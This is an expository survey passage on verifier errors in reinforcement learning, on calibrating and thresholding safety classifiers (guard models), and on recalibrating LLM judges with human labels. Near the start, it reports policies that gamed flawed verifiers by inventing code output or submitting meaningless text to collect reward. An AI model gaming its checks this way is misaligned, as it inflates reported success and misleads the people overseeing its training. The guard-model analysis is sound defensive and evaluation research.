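Constant error rates assume that the policy can't influence when the verifier makes a mistake. If a verifier accepts any answer in a certain style, the policy can earn the full reward by adopting the style. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to an exact checker for decimal arithmetic, then training OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B:

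- When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as with a clean checker.
- When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. According to Gupta and Joshi, it stopped at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for the clean checker.
- When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

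The two words had such different effects because a model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum, whereas to include "python", the models wrote code and made up its output. The false-positive rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome, since a rare trigger can become common once the policy finds it.

Huang and colleagues saw the same problem without planting any errors. They fine-tuned a small generative verifier, which raised its recall from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward jumped while its real accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or meaningless text. The original, less accurate verifier caused no such collapse and produced a better policy, with a peak average of 57.3 percent compared with 55.6. A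 verifier that gave its verdict without first writing a check also remained robust throughout training. Written checks help catch subtle errors, but they may give the policy more text to manipulate.

### Formal proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, so f is effectively zero. Precision is then 100 percent even if the policy rarely succeeds. The gains from drawing more attempts are limited only by the policy's ability, and failed attempts only use up computation.

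A formal statement may still not match what its author meant. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, for example, it can be proved whatever its conclusion. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 possible defects in five Lean benchmarks, 398 of them confirmed by formal proof. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. In another study, a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them had a precision of 84.5 percent.

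Base rates matter here too. Suppose translation errors make 5 percent of translated statements trivially true, and the other 95 percent are faithful. If a prover proves all of the trivial statements but only 2 percent of the faithful ones, then only 0.019/(0.019 + 0.05), or 28 percent, of its proofs establish what the author meant, although every proof is valid. But a person can check a statement once and then trust any valid proof of it.

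## How calibrated are safety classifiers, and where should their thresholds be set?

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, work at lower base rates than most verifiers because nearly all the messages a chat service receives are harmless. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) ran automatic filters over 21,012 prompts that people had sent to an experimental Taiwanese assistant. Annotators checked the 930 prompts the filters selected and marked 48 as unsafe. If the filters missed few others, about 0.2 percent of all the prompts were harmful. When harm is this rare, a badly placed threshold can make a guard model block far more harmless messages than harmful ones.

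### From two words to a score

Most guard models answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability of "unsafe", normalised over the two words as for a judge's A and B. If z_unsafe and z_safe are the words' logits,

score = sigmoid(z_unsafe − z_safe).

A difference of 2 between the logits gives a score of 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Flagging every message that scores above 0.5 has the same effect as taking the guard's more likely word as its answer, but any other threshold requires the score itself.

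Chu and colleagues use a slightly different score. They take the probability of the guard's first word among all possible words, and subtract it from 1 if that word is "safe". If "safe" has a probability of 0.6, "unsafe" 0.3 and all other words 0.1, their score is 0.4, while normalising over "safe" and "unsafe" gives 0.33. A threshold chosen for one formula may therefore be wrong for the other.

Some guards do not return a continuous score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) treats Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as having no adjustable threshold, because its verdict comes as a text label. But in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) obtained usable scores from Qwen3Guard by reading the probabilities of the verdict words. Some of the commercial services they tested return only categories such as Low, Medium and High, or whole numbers from 0 to 7, which leaves few possible thresholds.

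Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard, LLaDA-Guard, that works in the opposite direction. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and subtracts the logarithms:

s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe).

If half of all messages are harmful, a message with score s has probability sigmoid(s) of being harmful. For any other base rate, the score needs a correction.

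### What the first broad audit found

In an ICLR 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4 percent, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4 percent. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard were overconfident, with most of their verdicts above 90 percent confidence, but MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards were not. Errors were more often misses than false alarms. On one set of prompts, Llama-Guard3 missed 35 percent of the harmful ones and flagged 4 percent of the harmless ones.

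Calibration was worse on adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards. WildGuard's ECE was 34.9 percent on these prompts and 13.1 percent on the replies to them. Its F1 on the prompts was still 92.8 percent. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard catches.) If all the prompts were harmful, this F1 means that WildGuard was wrong on about 13 percent of them. Overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the error rate, so more than half of the ECE would have come from underconfidence in correct verdicts.

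Calibration also depended on which model had written the reply. Llama-Guard2's ECE was 5.8 percent on replies from Qwen and 39.4 percent on replies from Zephyr. Some of this spread is noise, since each group had only 33 to 69 replies, sorted into 15 bins.

Guards are poorly calibrated on replies partly because they also react to the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced every reply with a blank space, Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63 percent after harmless prompts and 16 percent after harmful ones. Tasawong and colleagues found that the same guard misjudged more than 99 percent of pairs in which a harmless prompt had a harmful reply, often marking both as safe.

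### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the scores without retraining the guards. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on every dataset.

*Contextual calibration* needs no labelled examples. It gives the guard a blank input, records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", then divides later probabilities by these and normalises the result. This is equivalent to moving the threshold on the original score from 0.5 to the blank input's score, so unlike temperature scaling, it can change verdicts. The table gives the average ECE in percent.

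| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Replies: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
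| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for replies. Most of the gains were small, and contextual calibration made WildGuard much worse on prompts. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 0.5 percent chance of being unsafe, so the correction lowers its threshold to 0.005. Its expected calibration error fell almost to zero on two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 34 to 59 percent on a dataset of mostly harmless prompts.

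A temperature fitted on similar data worked better. Fitting it on 100 labelled examples from the training half of the same dataset reduced Llama-Guard's ECE on prompts from 28.6 to 19.9 percent, compared with 26.0 percent for the temperature from XSTest.

### Audits from 2026

Hu compared four older guards (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B and an Aegis guard) with the six general-purpose models described earlier. The guards' ECE averaged 0.13 on datasets they had not trained on, compared with 0.205 for the general models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35 percent of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50 percent. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of the items it missed were of kinds it was not built to detect.

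A single ECE can hide a large difference in calibration between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything as harmful with high confidence.

Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guards on six datasets. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 8.8 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version was slightly better at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones, but its average F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was lower (82.8 compared with 84.9). On ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts, it also ranked messages better but had an F1 of 69, compared with 78 for LLaDA-Guard. A different threshold would probably have closed much of that gap.

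Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict have the same problem as judges that do so. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares such a guard with one that outputs only a label, on text and images. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3 percent, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5 percent. The reasoning guard put 99.8 percent of its scores at 0 or 1. When its threshold was strict enough to hold false alarms to 1 percent, it retained only about a tenth of its recall.

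Tasawong and colleagues studied messages that human annotators from Southeast Asia had found neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. The three safety classifiers they examined rarely gave these messages middling scores and rated most of them as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

These audits mainly cover open models. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

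### The threshold that minimises cost

Suppose that a false alarm costs c_FP and a miss costs c_FN. If a message is harmful with probability p, flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and letting it through costs p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 0.048.

Calibration matters most near the threshold. Suppose 10 percent of messages with a score of 0.02 are harmful. The rule lets these messages through, with an average loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 per message, when flagging them would give an average loss of 0.9. Guards that are overconfident when they classify messages as safe make this kind of error.

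Temperature scaling can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.048, although it doesn't at 0.5. If a guard needs a temperature of 2, a corrected score of 0.048 corresponds to a raw score of 0.0025. A service that applied the 0.048 threshold to raw scores would let through every message with a raw score between 0.0025 and 0.048, all of which it would block if it used corrected scores.

Hu uses the same costs to compare whole classifiers. If a share π of messages are harmful and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per message is

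(1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate.

With λ = 1, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest weighted error of the tested models when at most 5 percent of messages were harmful, because it seldom raised false alarms. At 5 percent, its weighted error was 0.12 per message, but flagging nothing would give only 0.05. With λ = 10 and the same share of harmful messages, the weighted error is 0.50 for flagging nothing, 0.36 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B.

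A classifier is worth using only if

(1 − π) × false-positive rate < π × λ × recall.

If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful and λ is 20, even a classifier that catches every harmful message needs a false-positive rate of about 2 percent or less. At their default threshold, the lowest false-positive rate among Hu's six general models was 9.8 percent.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often train and calibrate guards on data in which about half the messages are harmful. The scores are then too high for ordinary traffic. If harmful messages look the same in both settings, and harmless ones do too, the correction is to multiply the odds:

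new odds = old odds × (new odds of harm before seeing the message / old odds of harm before seeing the message).

On data where half the prompts are harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a prompt is harmful. When only 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9 percent.

The service can use the same formula to adjust the threshold instead of the scores. To flag messages whose true chance of harm exceeds 0.048, it should flag original scores above 0.98. For LLaDA-Guard, which was trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the correction is to add ln(1/999) = −6.9 to s before applying the sigmoid.

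Lek and colleagues point out that developers often don't know the base rate. Measuring it accurately also takes a large sample. If 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 10 harmful ones, so the estimate could easily be off by a third.

Benchmarks help little because their mix of harmful and harmless examples is arbitrary. In the prompt datasets that Liu and colleagues used, the share of harmful prompts ranges from 13 percent in ToxicChat to 100 percent in two others. An ECE measured on such data may be a poor guide to calibration on real traffic.

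Another option is to train on a realistic mixture of safe and unsafe prompts. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts, 7 percent of them unsafe. The resulting guard flagged one of 532 harmless test prompts (0.2 percent). A version trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts flagged five (0.9 percent) and caught slightly more of the unsafe ones, but it also had only a seventh as much training data. The difference is in the direction the odds formula predicts, though the experiment is too small to show how large the effect is.

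### Other rules for choosing a threshold

Many developers can't put a price on errors and choose a threshold in another way. These are the usual rules:

- Keep the default of 0.5.
- Choose the threshold with the best F1 on a test set.
- Maximise the *Youden index*, which is recall minus the false-positive rate.
- Choose the highest threshold that misses none of a set of known harmful messages.
- Fix the false-positive rate, for example at 1 percent.

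The table shows how widely the rules' results can differ for a hypothetical guard. The guard's evidence for harm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless messages and on 3 for harmful ones. Its scores are calibrated for data in which half the messages are harmful. The table applies each rule to 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and treats one missed harmful message as being as bad as 20 false alarms.

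| Rule | Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misses among 100 known harmful messages (typical result) | 0.05 | 29,500 | 1 | 29,500 |
| Best F1 on a half-harmful test set | 0.47 | 7,270 | 6 | 7,390 |
| Default, or best Youden index | 0.50 | 6,670 | 7 | 6,810 |
| Flag nothing | – | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| False-positive rate of 1 percent | 0.92 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,500 |
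| Best F1 on real traffic | 0.996 | 40 | 64 | 1,320 |
| Lowest cost | 0.98 | 250 | 42 | 1,100 |

The default threshold and the one that maximizes the Youden index agree here because the guard is calibrated for equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. The Youden index weights the two error rates equally, whatever the base rate. When there are 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, that threshold is right only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

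The best threshold for F1 depends on the base rate, so a threshold chosen on a benchmark may not suit real traffic. In Tasawong and colleagues' tests, F1 peaked near a threshold of 0.1 for ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, so 0.5 was a poor default for them. When scores are calibrated, the best threshold for F1 is half of the best F1, so a peak near 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only about 0.2. Both guards ranked messages far too well for that, so their scores for harmful messages must have been too low. The F1 of Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model, hardly changed with the threshold, and the model flagged too much throughout.

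Whether a threshold catches every known harmful message depends only on the one with the lowest score. Catching them all is also weak evidence that the threshold will catch new ones. A guard that catches all of 100 harmful examples could still miss up to 3 percent of similar messages, at 95 percent confidence.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compared this zero-miss rule with the Youden index on three toxicity classifiers they had trained. They modelled the hidden states of harmful messages as a mixture of bell curves and calculated how much of the mixture lay above each threshold. For a classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, this coverage was 55 percent with the Youden threshold and 100 percent with the zero-miss threshold. In a stricter test, they drew boxes around the hidden states of known harmful messages. Every classifier would call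 some points inside the boxes harmless with either threshold. These points may not correspond to any message a person could write, and the method can't turn them back into text.

Choosing a threshold for a fixed false-positive rate takes only harmless examples, which are easy to collect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) builds the detector itself from harmless examples too. It flags inputs whose hidden states look unusual, so the kinds of harm don't have to be known in advance. On Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.972 for a linear probe that was also trained on harmful examples. The paper also reports detection at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which is high for rare harms. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, only about 2 percent of flagged messages would be harmful, even if the detector caught every harmful one.

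### Conformal calibration

A threshold that gives 1 percent false alarms on a test set may give more on new messages. *Conformal calibration* chooses a threshold with a guarantee. It works as follows for 999 harmless examples and a limit of 1 percent:

1. Score all 999 examples with the finished guard.
2. Find the 10th highest score.
3. Flag a new message only if its score is higher than that.

If a new harmless message comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The guard flags the message only if its score is among the top 10, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1 percent. Ties can only lower this probability. This result holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or otherwise poor.

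The 1 percent is an average over possible sets of examples. For a particular set, the long-run false-positive rate will usually lie between 0.5 and 1.7 percent, and it exceeds 1 percent almost half the time. A developer who wants to be 95 percent sure of staying below 1 percent should use the 5th highest score instead. With fewer than 99 examples, the rule can guarantee 1 percent only by flagging nothing.

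In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the method on phishing and spam emails rather than harmful prompts. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. They set the threshold on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested it on 7,991 emails. For comparison, they also chose a threshold in the ordinary way on separate validation emails.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: recall | False positives | Conformal threshold: recall | False positives |
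|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three classifiers. Temperature scaling made no difference to any of them, and isotonic regression made no difference to Claude or GPT-4o. When a model gives only 10 or 11 different scores, there are only that many places to put a threshold, and neither method adds more.

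Chance is unlikely to explain why Claude's ordinary threshold gave four times the target rate, because a true rate of 4 percent would almost never appear as 1 percent in a sample of 1,705 legitimate validation emails. The treatment of ties is a likelier reason, since a rule that flags scores equal to the threshold can flag many emails with the same score at once. Part of the conformal method's advantage may therefore come from handling ties cautiously. Bista and colleagues note that an ordinary threshold chosen with the test labels could match the conformal method.

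That caution reduced GPT-4o's recall by more than a third. Averaging three runs with some randomness gave more distinct scores and raised recall to 73 percent, with false positives at 0.5 percent. The gain for BERT was modest but useful. If 2 percent of emails were phishing, the conformal threshold would reduce its false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

The guarantee fails if new harmless messages differ from the examples. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1 percent. A chat service could face the same problem after launching a product in a new country. The service would also have to repeat the procedure after every change to the guard. The guarantee doesn't cover missed attacks, so new kinds of attack don't affect it.

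### Thresholds in use

Operators often adjust the threshold to the application. *OpenGuardrails*, a platform for running guards, lets them set it as a "sensitivity" between 0 and 1. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for text and images, has a separate threshold for each category of harm, with different values for prompts and replies. The thresholds range from 10 to 99 percent. For replies in one health-related category, the threshold was 99 percent in one version of the guard and 41 percent in another version built on the same model, so a threshold means little apart from its classifier. Many of the thresholds are exactly 10 percent and none is lower, which suggests that the search for thresholds stopped there and that some categories needed a lower value.

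Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and leaves the operator to decide whether prompts with that label count as unsafe. Chu and colleagues at Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom tested it both ways. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe tripled the false-positive rate, to 3.9 percent. Of the 21 false alarms in that test, 18 concerned politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The researchers gave priority to avoiding false alarms because, in the company's experience of running guards, they annoy users and raise maintenance costs.

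An operator can estimate an upper bound on a safety classifier's false-positive rate without labelling any messages, by measuring how much traffic it flags. If it flags 0.5 percent of all messages and nearly all messages are harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.5 percent. This measurement doesn't show how many harmful messages the classifier misses.

Using two classifiers in sequence can reduce compute and false alarms. Suppose the first uses little compute, catches 98 percent of harmful messages and flags 5 percent of harmless ones. A second classifier, which uses more compute, checks only the flagged messages. If it catches 90 percent of the harmful messages it receives and flags 4 percent of the harmless ones, the pair catches 88 percent of harmful messages with a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent. The second classifier runs on only 5 percent of traffic, but it needs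 its own calibration because the first stage changes the base rate. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful overall, about 1 in 50 of those that reach the second stage is harmful.

The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged message. Bista and colleagues propose four responses for email, based on the share of legitimate emails that score at least as high: deliver it, send it to an analyst, send it to a specialist, or block it in a way that staff can undo. A chat service could pass a doubtful request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. If we assign a loss of 1 to refusing a harmless request, 0.2 to sending it to the weaker model, and 20 to missing a harmful one, rerouting lowers the threshold from 0.048 to 0.2/20.2, or about 0.01. This assumes the weaker model can't give harmful help. If it can, rerouting prevents only part of the harm, and the threshold should be higher.

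## Can a judge's confidence be corrected with a few human labels?

Setting a threshold by the seriousness of errors requires calibrated scores, which judges often don't provide. A recalibration map can correct a judge's scores, but fitting one takes human labels. These are expensive, so it matters how well a map fitted on a few dozen or a few hundred labels works, and whether it still works when the judge is used on another task.

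### Three recalibration maps

Temperature scaling fits one number, so it can only pull scores towards 0.5 or push them away from it. A judge that accepts too many answers also needs its scores shifted down. *Platt scaling* (Platt, 1999) adds a second number for this. *Beta calibration* adds a third, and *isotonic regression* allows any map that never decreases. In the table, s is the judge's score, its stated probability that an answer is correct.

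| Map | Corrected score | Numbers fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | sigmoid(logit(s)/T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | sigmoid(a × logit(s) + b) | 2 |
| Beta calibration | sigmoid(a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s) + c) | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | a staircase that never goes down | one per step |

Developers usually fit the first three by minimising log loss. Isotonic regression minimises the Brier score.

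Platt designed his method for classifiers whose scores have no fixed range, and some software still applies it to s instead of logit(s). In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) warn that this version pushes probabilities away from the centre, so it can't correct overconfidence and may damage scores that were already calibrated.

Beta calibration can treat acceptances and rejections differently. The parameter b controls the correction when s is near 1, because ln s is almost zero there, and a controls it when s is near 0. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows that the map is roughly two straight lines on a log-odds scale, meeting at s = 0.5. Beta calibration therefore suits a judge that is overconfident only when it accepts an answer. But a judge that accepts nearly everything produces few low scores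 from which to estimate a.

### A fit by hand

Suppose a judge scores ten answers and a person then marks them. The judge's average score is 66 percent, but only five answers are correct. To fit isotonic regression:

1. List the labels in order of the judge's score, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
2. Find a value that is higher than the next one, and replace both with their average. The first 1 and the 0 after it become ½ and ½.
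3. If the average is still higher than the next value, include that value too. The next label is 0, so all three become ⅓.
4. Continue until the values never decrease. The 1 and 0 at scores of 0.80 and 0.90 become ½ and ½.

The table compares the result with the other two maps, fitted to the same labels. Platt scaling gives a = 0.76 and b = −0.91. Beta calibration gives a = 0.35, b = 0.96 and c = −1.45.

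| Judge's score | Correct? | Isotonic | Platt | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.20 | No | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.40 | Yes | 33% | 23% | 22% |
| 0.60 | No | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.70 | No | 33% | 43% | 40% |
| 0.80 | Yes | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 0.90 | No | 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 79% | 80% |
| 0.98 | Yes | 100% | 89% | 91% |
| 0.99 | Yes | 100% | 93% | 95% |

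On these ten answers, the Brier score is 0.21 for the raw scores, 0.17 for Platt scaling and 0.12 for isotonic regression. The isotonic result is misleading because it comes from the labels used for fitting. Three correct answers were enough to produce a confidence of 100 percent. If the person had marked the last answer wrong, the top three values would all have dropped to 67 percent. One wrong answer at 100 percent confidence would make the log loss infinite, so developers often keep confidence values away from 0 and 100 percent.

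A correction needs more labels when it has more quantities to estimate. Fifty labels are enough to estimate a judge's overall accuracy to within about 7 points, which is often precise enough to shift its confidence usefully with Platt scaling. Isotonic regression estimates each step only from the labels that fall in it. A step where the judge is right 70 percent of the time needs about 84 labels for a standard error of 5 points, so five such steps need about 420.

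Platt scaling and beta calibration overfit differently. If nearly all the labels are the same, or the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, the fitted slope can fall to almost zero. The map then assigns every answer the same confidence, which is the average accuracy of the calibration set. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) limits overfitting in beta calibration by penalizing the fitted map for moving away from the one that leaves every score unchanged.

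The choice of calibration map matters less when labels are plentiful. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that switching from Platt scaling to isotonic regression or histogram binning changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most on mathematics questions. Both studies examined models' confidence in their own output, not in verdicts on other models' answers.

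*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct three judges that scored medical diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel. The researchers used 330 expert evaluations to fit a separate map for each judge on each of four criteria. The corrected scores were higher, and the judges agreed with each other much more closely. But the maps also squeezed the scores into a narrower range below the maximum of 5, which can make agreement look better without making the judges better at telling diagnoses apart.

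Correction can make a judge's scores match human ratings on average even when the scores predict individual ratings poorly. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), isotonic regression almost eliminated the average difference between judges' scores and workers' ratings, but replacing every score with a constant did about as well. The best corrected scores explained only 8.5 percent of the variance in individual ratings.

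### Using the judge's written critique

The judge's critique might show which of several answers with the same score deserve more trust. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, convert the critique into a list of numbers, φ, taken from the judge's final layer. They then predict the human rating with a linear regression:

predicted rating = θ · φ + w × (judge's score) + c.

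θ contains one weight for each number in φ. It can have thousands of weights when there are only hundreds of labels, so the training loss penalizes large weights, with the strength of the penalty chosen by cross-validation. If θ = 0, w = 1 and c = 0, the prediction is the judge's original score. The judge does not need to be retrained.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B-v2, a model trained for judging, on two sets of human ratings. The regressions used 859 labels for Summarize from Feedback (rated from 1 to 7) and 2,030 for HelpSteer2 (five rating levels). The table gives the mean squared error. Its last column is an estimate of the error from a straight-line correction of the score, without the critique.

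| Dataset and judge | Raw score | Critique and score | Score alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize from Feedback, Prometheus | 6.35 | 2.63 | 2.56 or less |
| Summarize from Feedback, Llama | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.63 or less |
| HelpSteer2, Prometheus | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.43 or less |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.42 or less |

The best straight-line fit from the judge's raw scores to the human ratings has a mean squared error of V(1 − r²), where V is the variance of the human ratings and r is their correlation with the raw scores. Sahoo and colleagues report r, and their regression results put an upper limit on V. Estimated this way, most of the large improvement comes from moving the scores onto the human scale. Only Llama on HelpSteer2 shows a possible benefit from the critique.

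The critique was more useful for choosing between two replies. One version of the method has the judge evaluate each reply separately, then predicts the preference from the difference between the critiques and the ratio of the scores. On Offset Bias, a synthetic dataset of good replies paired with fluent but flawed ones, 680 labels raised Llama's accuracy from 62 to 80 percent. Fine-tuning the judge reached 72 percent. On Nectar, where the labels are GPT-4's rankings, the same method reached 64 percent, below the 71 percent Llama achieved by comparing the replies directly. The regression may have learned to recognise the kinds of flaws planted in Offset Bias, which would not help on Nectar.

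With only 68 to 839 labels, depending on the dataset, the best regression beat the original judge on the main measure. Sahoo and colleagues measured accuracy, squared error and correlation but not calibration, so their results don't show whether the predicted preferences are reliable as probabilities. The abstract of the journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), limits the claim of consistent improvement to the measures the regressions optimise.

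### Correcting for length and other features

Maia Polo and colleagues use features that people can interpret, such as a reply's length. Their model, Bridge, assumes that people's ratings depend on a hidden quality score Z_human, and that the judge's version of this score is

Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …,

where each x is a feature and its γ is the amount by which the feature moves the judge away from people. The fitting has three steps:

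1. Get the judge's probability for each possible rating, from its token probabilities or from 50 sampled verdicts.
2. Convert these probabilities into a single number, Z_judge.
3. Find the values of β, γ and the cutoffs between ratings that best predict the human labels.

For yes-or-no ratings, Z_judge is the logit of the judge's probability of "yes", so without any features the method is the same as Platt scaling.

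The researchers tested Bridge on six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 to 320 human labels. They used two datasets: BigGen Bench, which has five-level ratings, and Chatbot Arena, where users choose a winner or declare a tie. Even without features, Bridge improved average accuracy, calibration and log loss over the raw judgments on both datasets. It did better than ordinary logistic regression on BigGen Bench and at least as well on Chatbot Arena.

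They then used the full datasets to look for features that judges and people weighed differently. All six judges gave less credit for length than people did. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also undervalued creative and engaging replies and overvalued bold text. For GPT-4.1, the length coefficient was −0.54 per standard deviation. If GPT-4.1 rates two replies as equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, this coefficient implies that people prefer the longer reply 63 percent of the time, assuming β = 1 and ignoring ties and other features.

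Earlier work found that judges favour long replies. Both findings can be true if a judge rewards length, but less than people do. In that case, removing the judge's preference for length could move its scores further from human ratings. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the difference to method, since they compared individual replies and the earlier work compared average scores of whole systems. Their results are associations, so length may stand in for something else that people value, such as detail. Adding features improved predictions less than the basic correction did.

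### Does a correction survive a change of task?

Afrin and Shihab fitted calibration maps on one task and applied them to another. Their eight tasks included school mathematics, reading comprehension, code and summarisation, with 40 answers per task. A judge received the question, a reference answer and the answer being tested, and stated the probability that the tested answer was correct. The labels came from automatic checks.

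A *transfer* is one judge moved from one task to another. The tests covered 1,176 transfers across 13 judges. Eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters account for 448 of them, four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters for 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 56. The other 448 come from retesting the first eight judges on answers from a different model.

A map does *harm* if it has a worse Brier score than the raw score on 24 test answers from the new task. The table covers the first 448 transfers.

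| Correction | Average Brier score | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Beta calibration, old task | 0.368 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, old task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, old task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, old task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

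Platt scaling does poorly here largely because of its second parameter, the intercept, which shifts scores to match accuracy on the old task. Accuracy on the new task may be very different. In 20 percent of the fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so every answer got nearly the same score. If 90 percent of answers were correct on the old task and 20 percent are correct on the new one, such a fit gives every answer a score of about 0.9, for a Brier score of about 0.65. Temperature scaling can't fail this way because it has no intercept and can flatten scores only toward 0.5.

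But reporting 0.5 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25, almost the same as the best result in the table. The raw scores were so poor that most of the benefit may have come from discarding the judges' confidence, so doing no harm is a low standard for a correction.

A poor correction was a greater risk for stronger judges. The four larger models had an average raw Brier score of 0.299, and Platt scaling fitted on the old task made the score worse in 55 percent of transfers. Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new task lowered their average score to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16 labels lowered the score from 0.232 to 0.180 and never made it worse in any transfer. Some of this improvement may come from learning how often answers on the new task are correct.

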